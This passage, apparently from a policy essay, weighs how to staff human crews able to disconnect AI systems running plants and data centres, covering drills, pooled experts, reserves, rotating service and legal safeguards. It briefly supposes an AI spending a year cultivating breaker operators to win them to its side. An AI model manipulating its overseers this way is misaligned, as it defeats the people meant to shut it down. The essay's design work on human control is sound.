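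A local crew at a reliable plant therefore needs simulators and drills almost as much as a crew on call does. If the 148,000 people on the on-call roster had to practise as many days a year as American reactor operators must work to keep a licence active, they would practise for 28 days instead of ten. The roster would then take up the time of about 18,700 full-time workers instead of 6,700, which is still only an eighth of what a permanent crew would require.

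The quality of the practice matters as well as the hours. Someone who spends 28 shifts watching software run a plant perfectly will know the screens well but may never have started a pump by hand. The annual test in Montana's original bill could have been more useful if owners had run the plant without AI for a day. That would show whether the manual controls still worked and whether the people on the roster turned up. Owners would be tempted to hold a meeting instead, because a full day's test would be expensive.

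A distant crew has no access to the site, however much it practises. One compromise would be to pool the difficult work and keep the simple work local. A central team with 20 experts on duty could run 50 plants, while each plant kept two people on duty who knew only how to disconnect the AI and open the breaker. That would take about 99 experts and 494 local workers, compared with 4,940 workers if every plant had its own team of 20 on duty. The two local people could not keep the plant running alone, so this design would suit a data centre better than a waterworks.

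### Reserves and rotating service

A reserve would need to consist of people with other jobs, as volunteer fire brigades do. Nurses, teachers and shop managers who live close enough to reach the local site could train for a few weeks and practise every year. An ageing country would then lose days of each person's labour rather than a whole career. Older people could also fill posts that need little strength, and recently retired plant operators would be especially useful for as long as they were available.

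Under rotating service, people would staff the posts full time for a fixed term and then return to ordinary work. If the 10,000 workers at data-centre breakers served two years each, the mandate would need 5,000 recruits a year, compared with 600 if people stayed until they chose to leave. That is still only 0.1 per cent of the people who start work in America each year. After ten years, 40,000 former operators would be available as a reserve.

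Rotation would also make the operators harder to win over, since one whom an AI had spent a year cultivating might be replaced a few months later. But it would regularly bring in new people, some of whom might have volunteered because they were already on the AI's side.

It works only where training is short. If training takes m years and the term of service is T years, then

share of time spent doing the job = T ÷ (T + m).

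Under rotation, a worker who trains for three weeks and then serves a two-year term spends 97 per cent of that time on the job. With five years' training, about what a large airport's controllers need, the share falls to 29 per cent. Two-year terms in a whole-crew mandate would also require 2.5 million recruits a year, or 59 per cent of everyone entering the labour force, which amounts to conscription. Rotation could therefore strengthen only a narrow mandate.

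An owner could also use any reserve to help break a refusal to work, as the government used supervisors and military controllers in 1981. To prevent that, the law could let only a safety regulator call up reservists, and let any single reservist keep the breaker open until an independent investigator had looked into the reason for the shutdown.
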